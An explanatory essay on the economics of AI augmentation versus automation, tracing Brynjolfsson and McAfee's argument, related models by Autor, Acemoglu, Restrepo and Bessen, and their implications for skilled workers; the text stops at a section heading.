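# Augmentation versus Automation: Brynjolfsson and McAfee's Distinction and the Evidence on AI and Skilled Workers

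## Tasks, substitutes and complements: the economics behind the distinction

Automation is when a machine does a task that a person used to do, as when a cash machine hands out notes that a bank teller used to count. Augmentation is when a machine makes a person better at a task or able to do a new one, as when a microscope lets a doctor see bacteria. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), popularised the distinction in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They argued that machines that imitate people lower the value of human work, while machines that extend people's abilities raise it. Much of the debate about artificial intelligence and skilled jobs now draws on that claim. According to the labour economics behind it, which is older than the book, the claim holds only under several conditions.

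### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study technology usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, such as drafting a contract clause, because machines seldom take over a whole job at once. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) notes that AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but that O*NET, the US database of what each occupation involves, lists 26 other tasks for radiologists, including comforting worried patients and agreeing a care plan with other doctors. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) found a similar pattern in the 271 occupations of the 1950 US census, which it followed up to 2010. Several had vanished, mostly because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a newer technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Bessen attributed only the disappearance of elevator operators largely to automation. The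 data end well before the current generation of AI, so they cover only computers and earlier machines.

Most later work builds on the model in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), in which Autor, Levy and Murnane argued that computers follow explicit rules. They called a task "routine" if a programmer can write down all the steps in advance, as with adding up a ledger or moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. A task is "nonroutine" if people can do it without being able to state the rules. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this point ("We can know more than we can tell") and gave examples such as persuading, managing and solving unfamiliar problems.

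Their formal model has one line of production:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) · N^β

Here Q is output, R is routine work by people, C is computing power, N is nonroutine work by people, and β, a number between 0 and 1, gives the weight of nonroutine work. Routine work and computing power are added together inside the bracket, so a firm will use whichever is cheaper. The bracket is multiplied with nonroutine work, so more of one makes the other more productive. Suppose β is one half and computing becomes 1% cheaper. Pay for routine work must also fall by 1%, because otherwise firms would use the computer, and pay for nonroutine work rises by 1%. Some workers then move from routine to nonroutine tasks, and computers fill the gap they leave.

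In economics, a machine is a *substitute* for a person's work if having more of the machine lowers demand for that work, and a *complement* if having more of it raises that demand. The same computer can be a substitute for the clerk who adds up the sales figures and a complement to the manager who decides what to do about them. Both relations often occur within a single job. In their review *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) compare production to a checklist on a car assembly line. A robot can replace the welder on the chassis, but nobody can sell a car without brakes, so cheaper welding makes the person who fits the brakes more useful.

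To test the model, Autor and his co-authors combined census data with ratings of occupations by US government examiners. They scored each kind of task against its 1960 distribution, on a scale of 100 where the 1960 average was 50. Between 1970 and 1998 the score for nonroutine work with other people rose by 11.5 points and the score for nonroutine analysis by 6.8, while routine mental work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3. The shifts were largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest, and the model could account for 60% of the estimated rise in relative demand for college graduates over the same period. However, the ratings were coarse, and an industry's routine share in 1960 explained only a tenth of the variation in later computer use.

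The list of tasks thought safe from automation has aged badly. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane gave driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque as examples of nonroutine work. Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that the line between routine and nonroutine no longer separates what generative AI can do from what it cannot, because these systems learn unstated rules from examples. The task-by-task reasoning does not depend on where that line falls.

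### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo separate the forces that determine whether demand for workers falls when a machine takes over some tasks in a job. Their 2018 paper, *Modeling Automation*, arranges all the tasks in an economy in a line, with machines doing those below a certain point and people doing the rest. Automation moves that point upwards, which has two effects.

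When machines take over tasks, the people who did them crowd into the tasks that remain. This *displacement effect* always pulls wages down. The *productivity effect* pushes wages up. Because the machines are cheaper, goods cost less and people buy more, including things that need human work. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is larger.

The result implies that the machines most harmful to workers are mediocre ones. A machine that does for $95 what a worker did for $100 displaces the worker and saves only $5 to spend elsewhere, while a machine that does the task for $5 displaces the same worker but saves $95. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first kind "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough for firms to adopt. In their worked example, where people and machines are equally productive at every task, automation lowers wages whenever the capital stock is between 2 and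 6.5 times annual output. The United States is within that range, at about 3 times.

The third effect comes from *new tasks* in which people have the advantage. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call it reinstatement because it brings labour back into production. Fibre-optic cable and heating systems that sense whether a room is occupied, for example, gave electricians new kinds of wiring to plan and maintain (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson 2026, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*). New tasks always raise labour demand in the model, but they need not arrive as fast as automation removes old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 breakdown of industry data suggests that they failed to keep pace for about three decades, as displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly than before.

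### When faster work means more jobs, and when fewer

The productivity effect depends largely on how customers respond to a lower price. *Demand elasticity* measures this response as the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent.

Suppose ten lawyers write 100 contracts a year. AI doubles each lawyer's output from 10 contracts to 20, and competition between firms halves the price. If customers still bought 100 contracts, five lawyers would be enough. But customers will usually buy more at half the price, and how much more depends on the elasticity of demand. Halving a price amounts to many successive one-percent cuts, so the quantity bought grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the elasticity.

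| Demand elasticity | Contracts bought at half the price | Lawyers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | about 7 |
| 1 | 200 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 283 | about 14 |

The technology is identical in all three rows. In Bessen's general rule, output is A·L, where L is the number of workers and A is output per worker, and competition keeps the price at the wage divided by A. A 1% rise in A then changes employment by the elasticity of demand minus 1, in percent, so employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

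Most experiments have measured gains well below a doubling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts typical gains at 15 to 30% in real workplaces. With a 25% gain, the same arithmetic leaves about 9 lawyers at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 11 at 1.5, so the number of lawyers changes in the same direction as with a doubling, but by less.

The example also generously assumes that AI is free, that lawyers' pay is fixed and that customers get the whole saving. If firms cut the price by only a quarter and kept the rest of the saving, then even at an elasticity of 1.5 customers would buy 154 contracts and fewer than 8 lawyers would have work. If only ten lawyers are available when demand calls for 14, their pay will rise before their numbers do. And if clients can get a sound contract from the AI with no lawyer involved, extra demand for contracts will no longer create extra demand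 for lawyers, whatever the elasticity.

The elasticity of demand also changes over time. By Bessen's rough estimates, it fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* explains the fall for cloth. In the early 1800s the average adult had one set of clothing, and cheaper cloth let people buy a second and a third, but by the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets. During the nineteenth century output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and employment grew. By 2011 the wider industry of cotton and synthetic cloth had 16,000 production workers, down from over 300,000 in 1958. Trade caused some of that loss, but Bessen attributes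 most of the long decline in such industries to technology and changing demand.

So the question for any skilled occupation is whether demand for its services can still grow substantially, as demand for cloth could in 1810, or is mostly met, as it was in 1995. In 2019 Bessen thought many services were still at the earlier stage, and noted that the number of paralegals had grown as software for searching legal documents spread. But he limited the forecast to ten or twenty years because AI might saturate those markets too, or become able to replace some occupations entirely.

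### Three meanings of "augmentation"

Writers on AI use "augmentation" to mean at least three different things, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

For Brynjolfsson, augmentation means enabling people to do things they never could before. In *The Turing Trap*, this makes people and machines complements almost by definition, because the new activity requires both, and workers therefore remain indispensable and keep their bargaining power.

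In growth theory the word is part of a technical term, *labour-augmenting* technical change. Economists write output as a production function, F(K, A·L), in which K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour and A multiplies labour. If A doubles, every hour of work counts as two. This kind of change need not involve anyone doing anything new, and it does not guarantee that jobs will be kept. In the example of the lawyers above, A doubled and, at an elasticity of 0.5, three of the ten were no longer needed.

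Labour-augmenting change can also harm workers when they and machines are hard to substitute for one another. If ten operators run ten machines at full capacity and each operator becomes twice as fast, the factory needs only five operators. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that across a whole economy a 1% rise in A changes wages by 1 − s/ε percent, where s is capital's share of income and ε, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily firms can switch between capital and labour. Wages fall if ε is smaller than s. With the values they consider realistic (s of 0.3 to 0.4, ε of 0.5 to 1), wages rise by 0.2 to 0.7 percent. On those numbers, labour-augmenting change is mainly a risk to particular occupations with sluggish demand, and much less of a risk to workers in general.

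Acemoglu and Restrepo disagree with Bessen about whether to describe automation as labour-augmenting. Suppose AI drafts contracts and lawyers check them. Bessen would count this as labour-augmenting change because output per lawyer rises. Acemoglu and Restrepo would call it automation because drafting has passed from people to machines. In their model, automation always lowers labour's share of income, however easily firms can switch between people and machines. Both descriptions fit the facts. Bessen's is enough for counting jobs in one industry, provided the machine never does the whole job. Acemoglu and Restrepo's better shows what each worker loses, which matters to a junior lawyer whose job was drafting.

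The newest meaning of augmentation is a label on records of AI use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classifies a conversation as augmentation when the user learns something, iterates on a task or gets feedback from the model. In its January 2026 Economic Index, just over half of conversations on Claude.ai were classified this way. Automated use was dominant in the traffic that customers' own software sends to Claude. The classification is based on five types of interaction, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). It describes how a person works with the tool, but does not measure whether demand for anyone's labour rises afterwards. If a small-business owner goes back and forth with Claude over a lease and then never calls a lawyer, the conversation counts as augmentation even though Claude substituted for the lawyer.

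### Two meanings of "skilled"

The meaning of "skilled" also varies between studies. In the older literature on computers and wages, skilled workers were educated workers, in practice usually those with a college degree, and the main finding was that computers made them more productive while often replacing people with less schooling. Studies of generative AI tend to compare novices with experienced staff within a single occupation, as the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues shows.

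The same person can be skilled in one sense and not in the other. A law graduate in the first month at a firm is skilled by education but a novice by experience. An aircraft mechanic with twenty years' experience may have no degree, but has vocational training and a federal certificate. A tool that helps new lawyers catch up with senior ones narrows the productivity gap between novices and experienced workers. It may also widen the gap between more and less educated workers, by raising lawyers' productivity relative to that of people in jobs where the tool is of little use. The review contains evidence on both gaps. AI could affect more of the work in better-paid occupations, and inexperienced workers tend to gain most from it on simple tasks.

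## What Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued, 2011 to 2014

Brynjolfsson and McAfee made their case in two books. *Race Against the Machine* (2011) was mostly about why computers had begun to do work that economists had thought safe from automation. *The Second Machine Age* (2014) sorts the effects of digital technology into "bounty", meaning more and cheaper goods, and "spread", meaning wider gaps in income and wealth. The contrast between machines that replace people and machines that complement them comes mainly from chapter 11, and they turned it into advice in chapter 12. They relied on economic theory, published data and what they had seen on visits to inventors and companies, and ran no experiments of their own.

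### The shrinking list of safe tasks

The second chapter of *Race Against the Machine* begins with *The New Division of Labor* (2004), by Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, two of the three economists who developed the 2003 model of routine and nonroutine tasks. Levy and Murnane again sorted tasks by whether a programmer could write down rules for doing them. They concluded that computers could not easily replace truck drivers, who have to judge when to turn left across oncoming traffic. The evidence at the time supported them. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant covered less than eight miles. But in 2010 Google announced that its converted Toyotas had driven more than 140,000 miles with only minor help from the person behind the wheel.

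Brynjolfsson and McAfee then did the same with complex communication, the other ability that Levy and Murnane had expected to stay human. They described the translation program GeoFluent in the chapter reproduced in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* About 90% of the customers and employees who tried it in online chats at one technology company found the translations useful. They also described Watson, the IBM computer that beat two *Jeopardy!* quiz show champions in 2011 and won more than three times as much money as the runner-up.

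They attributed the run of surprises to exponential growth in computing power. In an old story, the inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, roughly the crop of one large field, and the amounts become unmanageable on the second half of the board. Brynjolfsson and McAfee counted from 1958, when US statisticians first listed information technology as a category of business investment. With a doubling every 18 months, computing reached the 33rd square in 2006. The date is only illustrative, since a doubling time of two years would move it to 2022. But if computing power keeps doubling, any list of things that computers cannot do will soon be out of date, including Brynjolfsson and McAfee's own.

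Their example closest to skilled work was legal discovery, in which lawyers search a company's documents for evidence before a trial. They quoted an estimate from the *New York Times* that software could let one lawyer do the work of 500. A firm called Blackstone Discovery had helped analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000, and when a lawyer from a chemical company used such software to recheck old cases, he found that his colleagues had been only 60% accurate. If the estimate is right, demand for document review would have to grow 500-fold to keep all the reviewers busy. Yet Bessen noted in 2019 that the number of paralegals grew while this kind of software spread. The software substituted for people reading documents, but not necessarily for legal staff in general.

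Brynjolfsson and McAfee also presented a fall in sales workers relative to GDP as part of a long decline in sales jobs. The United States had 2.08 sales workers for every million dollars of real GDP in 1995 and 1.79 in 2002, a fall of nearly 14%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the number of sales workers must have risen by something like 8%, given that real GDP grew by about a quarter over those seven years. Each worker was supporting more output, which can happen when machines replace some sales staff and also when they make the remaining staff more effective.

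Their remedy in 2011 was to compete with machines as partners instead of rivals. *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*, an article version of the argument in MIT Sloan Management Review, cites freestyle chess as an example of such partnership, along with Foldit, a computer game whose players worked out the structure of an enzyme from a retrovirus.

### Three routes to technological unemployment

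John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1930 of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected it to be temporary. In chapter 11 of *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee named three reasons it might last, which were inelastic demand, rapid change and severe inequality.

Demand is inelastic when, as with the lawyers, clients buy only a few more contracts after the price halves. This can easily cost jobs in one industry. It is harder to argue that it would do so across a whole economy, because customers who save money on contracts spend it on something else, which someone has to produce. Work would run short everywhere only if people ran out of things to want, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee did not believe they would. They wrote that as long as people have unmet needs, unemployment is a sign that "we simply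 aren't thinking hard enough about what needs doing".

When technology changes rapidly, new jobs exist but people cannot move into them in time. Suppose a worker needs ten years to learn a new skill and machines make the average skill obsolete in five. Each wave of displaced workers would eventually find work, but another wave would always follow. In this case, the pace of adjustment matters as much as the technology. Brynjolfsson took that view in an interview for WBUR's *Will Smarter Computers Lead To A Better World?* (2014), where he rejected slowing technology down and asked for faster changes in skills, organisations and institutions.

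Severe inequality can cause unemployment by lowering pay. If most of the gains go to the owners of machines and to a few people with rare abilities, the market wage for everyone else could fall. Few people will work for a wage that doesn't cover food and rent, even if employers would hire anyone at a low enough wage, as in a simple textbook market. So a person whose work is worth less than that to every employer stays unemployed, however flexible the market is.

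### The androids and the cook

The same chapter contains a thought experiment that takes this last route to its limit. A company starts selling androids that can do everything a human worker can do, including building more androids. They are cheap to buy, cost almost nothing to run and never stop. Output soars, and competition pushes the price of goods down towards the cost of raw materials. Employers replace nearly all their workers, and new companies still start up but use androids too. The owners of androids, land and other assets receive all the income, while people with only their labour to sell earn nothing. This economy has enormous bounty and the widest possible spread. The experiment was meant to show that no economic law guarantees jobs when technology improves.

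In a variant, the androids can do everything except cook. Anyone who has lost another job can apply to be a cook, so restaurants can pay much less and still fill their kitchens. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, of whom 50 cook for 40 hours a week at $20 an hour. Androids take the other 950 jobs. The restaurants still need 2,000 hours of cooking a week, and if competition for the work drives pay down to $5 an hour, the town's cooks together earn $10,000 a week instead of $40,000. Brynjolfsson and McAfee allowed one exception, the superstar chef whose skill or reputation nobody else can copy.

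This variant fits poorly with the more hopeful claim that Brynjolfsson and McAfee went on to make. The cooks do the one thing that machines cannot, and the androids complement their work by supplying cheap ingredients and ovens. The cooks' pay falls anyway, because most displaced workers can cook or learn to. To gain from machines, a worker needs an ability that both the machines and most other people lack.

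The result also depends on the assumption that total hours of cooking stay the same. If nearly everything else became free, people might eat out far more often. If they wanted twenty times as many restaurant meals, the town would need all 1,000 of its workers in kitchens, and the cooks' pay might well rise. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect, and fixing the hours rules it out. How the cooks fare therefore depends partly on who owns the androids. Fixed hours are a reasonable assumption if a handful of people own them all, since those owners can eat only so many dinners, but a much less reasonable one if ownership is widely shared.

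In *Into The Future*, a published extract from the chapter, Brynjolfsson and McAfee drew two lessons from the experiments. The first was that the better machines can substitute for workers, the more likely they are to drive down the wages of people with similar skills. The second was that machines can have very different strengths from people, and when engineers build on those differences, production is more likely to need both. The human contribution then becomes more valuable as the machines improve, because "it's great to be a complement to something that's increasingly plentiful". Cheap cars, for instance, were good for people who owned land beside a main road. They added that such machines could help produce goods that neither people nor imitations of people could make alone, so that productivity rises through higher output rather than staff cuts.

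Brynjolfsson and McAfee stated both lessons as likelihoods, writing "more likely" each time. The claim that imitation always lowers wages and extension always raises them is a later simplification.

### Freestyle chess

In chapter 12, Brynjolfsson and McAfee used chess as evidence that people and machines can do better together. They drew on an account by the former world champion Garry Kasparov, who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. Kasparov (2010) observed in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that computers tend to be strong where people are weak, and the reverse. In 1998 he therefore arranged a match in León, Spain, in which he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer during play. The computers caught tactical blunders and supplied a database of past games, which left the players freer to think about strategy.

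Kasparov and Topalov drew 3–3 when both played with a computer. A month earlier Kasparov had won 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. He explained that the computer had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. So it helped the weaker player more, at least over those six games, and made one of Kasparov's best skills worth less.

The better-known event came in 2005, when the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament that anyone could enter, in teams with other people or computers. Several groups of strong grandmasters entered, each using several computers. Early on, teams of people and machines beat even the strongest computers playing alone. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But two American amateurs using three computers at once won the tournament. According to *The Humachine*, a book about business and AI, they were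 Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, friends from a chess club in New Hampshire who both had day jobs.

Kasparov credited their skill at getting the computers to look deeply at the right positions. He ranked a weak player with a machine and a better process above a strong computer alone and, more surprisingly, above a strong player with a machine and an inferior process.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee used the story to show that people still had something to contribute after machines had overtaken them, and the economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess in the same way at about the same time. The story illustrated that point well in 2014, though chess programs have since surpassed the mixed teams. Even apart from that progress, it is limited as evidence about skilled workers because it describes one tournament, which made no attempt to vary the players, the machines and the process separately,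 and "process" is a name for whatever the winners did well. The grandmasters were the skilled workers, with the longest training and the most experience, and they lost to people whose skill lay in handling computers. If a law firm worked like the tournament, AI would raise the value of human work but leave senior partners worse off.

A chess tournament also has no customers or wages. It can show that a person and a machine together perform better than the machine alone, which is necessary for the person to keep the job, but it can't show whether anyone would pay for more such people.

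### What people were expected to do better

In chapter 12 Brynjolfsson and McAfee named three mental abilities in which they expected people to keep an advantage for some time. The first was ideation, or coming up with new ideas. The second was large-frame pattern recognition, which means making sense of a whole situation through several senses at once when nobody has specified in advance which facts matter. The third was the most complex forms of communication, such as reassuring, persuading or negotiating with someone whose mood and motives are unclear.

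All three have forerunners in the 2011 book. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote there that computers could not write great novels or generate good business ideas. They also described a doctor who compares test results with accumulated medical knowledge and considers whether the patient is holding something back or has an odd skin tone. The qualifier "large-frame" seems to be a concession prompted by the Google car. Levy and Murnane had treated pattern recognition in general as a human strength, but ten years later Brynjolfsson and McAfee claimed only the large-frame kind.

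The list in chapter 12 covers mental work. In *How to stay ahead of robots in the 'second machine age'*, an interview from the same winter, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014) added jobs that depend on dexterity and personal contact. McAfee pointed out that no robot could yet climb over a bridge to repair it or fix a school's boiler, and Brynjolfsson expected growth in nursing, elder care and kindergarten teaching. Many of these jobs do not require a college degree. Their advice therefore did not imply that education was the only protection against automation, although in the same interview they wanted more Americans to go to college.

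The most concrete prediction was about medicine. IBM was then adapting Watson to diagnosis with two medical centres, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee predicted that a doctor working with Watson would do better than either alone. This follows from the three abilities, because the computer can search far more medical literature than anyone could read, while the doctor examines the patient and notices what is missing from the notes.

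Researchers can test this prediction by giving the same cases to doctors, to the machine and to the two together. The prediction does not cover how many doctors a hospital would hire. If doctors work faster with the machine, the hospital may need fewer of them for the same patients. By 2017 McAfee had changed his mind about diagnosis, saying in BCG's *Confessions of an AI Optimist* that he did not think people would remain essential to it. He still expected medicine to need human compassion for a long time. An extract from Brynjolfsson and McAfee's next book was about machines that were getting good at producing new ideas in industrial design, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *What if Machines are Better than Humans at Creativity?* (2017).

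### Had machines become substitutes?

Reviewers and columnists often summarized the 2014 book as a contrast between two machine ages. In the first, steam engines and later machines supplied muscle power but needed people to direct them, so machines and workers were complements. In the second, computers also do the directing, so machines have become substitutes. Thomas Friedman gave a similar account in a January 2014 column that ran in The Press Democrat. McAfee told him that the inventions of the Industrial Revolution all needed people to make decisions about them, and Brynjolfsson told him that in many cases machines now made better decisions than people. But Friedman wrote only that people and machines "may increasingly be substitutes".

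Brynjolfsson and McAfee's own statements are more qualified than the slogan. In the WBUR interview, Brynjolfsson said that the new technologies "are not necessarily complements" and are substitutes "in some cases". In Chapter 1, he and McAfee wrote that workers with "special skills or the right education" had better prospects than ever because they could use technology to create value, while people with only ordinary skills had never been worse placed. In Chapter 11, they add that engineers can influence the balance by what they choose to build.

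The contrast also oversimplifies the first machine age, when power looms replaced hand weavers, whose craft took years to learn. It is fairer to say that Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected substitution to spread into mental work, harming mostly people with ordinary skills, and thought that better design and faster adaptation could offset some of the damage.

This leaves unclear what they expected to happen to skilled workers, which is the question that matters most in the present debate. A lawyer who reviews documents has the right education, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee had already described software that could do the work of hundreds of such lawyers. Whether this lawyer's skills are "special" or "ordinary" becomes clear only after the software has affected the demand for lawyers. "Special skills or the right education" also combines experience, talent and schooling, which later research would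 show matter in quite different ways when workers use AI.

### A recommendation without a measure

Brynjolfsson and McAfee did not define a measure for sorting technologies into complements and substitutes. To test which a technology was, they would have had to track demand for people's work as it spread, with other causes held constant. Their 2014 book contains examples, charts and theory, but no such test. A broadly sympathetic essay in Prospect called it "a rather old-fashioned economics book", built on anecdote, theory and extrapolation.

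The phrase that did most to popularise augmentation comes from a recommendation. At the end of the extract from chapter 11, Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that people can do more to invent technologies and business models that "augment and amplify" human abilities, instead of automating existing sources of value. They were addressing engineers and entrepreneurs, and made no claim about how many technologies of each kind were then in use. Evidence that most AI replaces people would therefore not refute the recommendation. It would refute only the forecast that well-designed machines raise the value of human work, and only if someone could first identify those machines without looking at wages. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson later developed the recommendation into an argument about incentives and policy.

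The economist Robert Gordon doubted that digital technology had affected the economy much. He pointed out that US productivity grew by an average of 2.36% a year from 1891 to 1972, but by only 1.59% from 1972 to 2012, despite personal computers and the internet. He considered driverless cars a minor advance compared with the invention of the car. Prospect replied that the great inventions of 1879 also took about three decades to speed up productivity, and that official statistics miss much of the value of free digital goods. Gordon's figures are good evidence that computers had not transformed the economy by 2012, but they do not help to decide between augmentation and automation, since either would raise output per hour.

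### Older and newer versions of the idea

Engineers had proposed using computers to extend human thought half a century earlier. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for instance by finding data or plotting graphs. He knew that his sample was only one person. He wanted computers to take over that preparatory work while people set the goals, asked the questions and judged the answers. He also regarded the partnership as temporary. It might last ten years or five hundred, after which machines might do the thinking by themselves.

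Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, gave augmentation its name in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He used the word to mean increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Engelbart treated the person, the tools, the language, the working methods and the training as one system. He had people write with a pencil tied to a brick to show how much depends on the tool. His emphasis on method and training is close to what Kasparov later called process.

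Licklider and Engelbart wanted to extend human ability and were not writing about wages. Brynjolfsson and McAfee combined that aim with the economists' concept of a complement, which turned a design principle into a claim about pay. But a tool can fully meet Engelbart's definition and still lower demand for the people who use it, as the example of the lawyers and their contracts shows.

Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Julia Kirby, an editor at *Harvard Business Review*, presented the idea to managers in 2015. They suggested that companies ask what new things people could achieve with better machines, rather than which human tasks a machine could soon do more cheaply. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Learning to Work with Our Increasingly Smart Machines* (2016) summarises the five strategies that Davenport offered to workers. They can "step in" and learn to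 monitor and improve the system, "step up" to decisions too broad for it, or "step forward" and build the next system. They can also "step aside" into work such as selling or motivating people, or "step narrowly" into a speciality too small to be worth automating.

Stepping aside and stepping narrowly both move workers away from what machines do, and neither requires using a machine. Davenport and Kirby thus used "augmentation" more loosely than *The Second Machine Age* ever does, since their strategy includes retreating from machines. Davenport expected most knowledge workers to lose tasks rather than whole jobs, but he suggested that a firm might need eight lawyers instead of ten. Eight would be enough if each lawyer became 25% more productive and clients bought no more legal work.

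## The case for steering AI towards augmentation

Advice to build machines that extend people's abilities is useful only if engineers can choose what to build, and governments have a reason to act on it only if engineers and firms tend to choose badly. Brynjolfsson argued for both points in *The Turing Trap*. Acemoglu and colleagues also did so in their February 2026 paper on "pro-worker" AI, using five categories of technology instead of two. Their critics generally accept that technology can develop in more than one direction, but doubt that anyone can tell beforehand which direction will help workers, or that markets tend to favour the wrong one.

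### From imitation to dependence

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine was intelligent by asking whether people could tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks that too many researchers and firms have since made imitation their goal, and that this harms workers by weakening their bargaining power. According to the economic theory of incomplete contracts, whoever controls an asset essential to production has a say in how to divide the proceeds. Most valuable knowledge used to be in people's heads. An employer could not buy it outright, and no one person could know everything that even a medium-sized business needs, so income and influence were spread among many people. But a company can own, copy and sell knowledge that it has written down or trained into a model. A machine that can do a worker's job therefore removes the worker's bargaining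 power, while a machine that cannot do the job without the worker preserves it.

The second step is political. A fully automated economy could in principle support everyone, but people whose work nobody needed would depend on the goodwill of those who controlled the machines, and could not stop them if they withdrew their support. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, a stable state in which people without power have no way to gain any. He compares it with free trade, where economists had proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners gained political power and went back on the bargain.

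The argument holds for people like the superstar chef, who have rare knowledge. Workers with common skills, like the other cooks in the android town, can bargain only as a group, and the essay does not discuss unions.

### Why engineers, managers and governments lean towards imitation

Copying a human ability is convenient for engineers because people have already shown that the task is possible and useful. There is no such assurance for a task that neither people nor machines have ever done. Brynjolfsson adds that imitating people is often harder and less valuable than building machines that do what people cannot. Comforting a baby or picking the ripest blueberry relies on abilities that people evolved over millions of years, while machines can easily see X-rays or search billions of web pages.

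Managers like automation because they can swap a machine into one task, leave the rest of the business alone and compare the results before and after. Labour is the largest item in most companies' budgets, and cutting costs is often easier than expanding a market. Many investors also favour "scalable" businesses, which often means businesses that can grow without hiring.

Taxes add to the pressure. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and owners could also defer tax on their gains or escape it by leaving the assets to heirs. Brynjolfsson imagines two AI ventures that each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The second pays far less in total tax. The comparison is a little unfair, since the first venture also generates a thousand salaries to tax. The distortion is clearer for a single task. Suppose taxes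 add 25% to the cost of a worker and 5% to the cost of software. A worker who would do the task for $90 then costs the firm $112.50, and $100 software costs $105. The firm buys the software even though the worker was cheaper before tax.

### Ancient Greece, fully automated

In Brynjolfsson's best-known thought experiment, Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, builds machines 3,500 years ago that can do all the work in Greece, from herding sheep and making pots to chanting over the sick. The Greeks have unlimited leisure, but they still live in a world of clay pots and horse-drawn carts, without vaccines or telephones. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, which also created new kinds of work. About 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Similarly, Jeff Bezos could have saved a little money by putting robot cashiers into ordinary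 bookshops. Instead, Amazon offered a far larger selection, customer reviews and shopping at any hour.

The story shows that cheaper versions of old goods have limited value. But it favours augmentation only if new goods also need human work. If machines invented a new medicine and made it in a factory without staff, patients would benefit just as much. New goods created jobs in the past because nobody could build such a factory, but future goods may not.

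Amazon has been better for customers than for workers. The company created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. These jobs were new but badly paid, because most people could learn them quickly, and automation now threatens many of them.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call a technology *pro-worker* if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise here means scarce know-how that is necessary for valuable work. A school crossing guard and an air traffic controller both prevent collisions, but the guard earns about $40,000 a year and the controller about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, while a controller needs years of training.

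| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks faster | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
| Capital-augmenting: an existing machine gets better or cheaper | A lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
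| Automating: a machine takes over a task | A robot that installs cables | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers can do a task that once needed experts | A clip-on blood-oxygen meter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | May rise or fall |
| New task-creating: people have to do things nobody did before | Fibre-optic networks | Rises | Rises |

In this scheme, only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers, which is a much stricter test than Brynjolfsson's. He illustrated augmentation with the bulldozer, since an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. In the newer scheme, a bulldozer is like the cable stripper, and builders gain from it only if customers want enough extra digging.

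Acemoglu and his co-authors support the emphasis on new tasks with the history of labour's share of income. If technology had only automated work, that share would have shrunk steadily since the Industrial Revolution. But in the United States it rose over the first eight decades of the twentieth century, and in 2020 it was 60.5% in Northern America, against 51% in Latin America and the Caribbean, where firms automate less. They attribute the difference mainly to new tasks, though rich and poor regions differ in many other ways. New tasks can come too late for the people who need them. The earnings of British weavers fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, long before railways and clerical work raised wages. In US manufacturing, labour's share of the value produced fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

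### One aircraft, three tools

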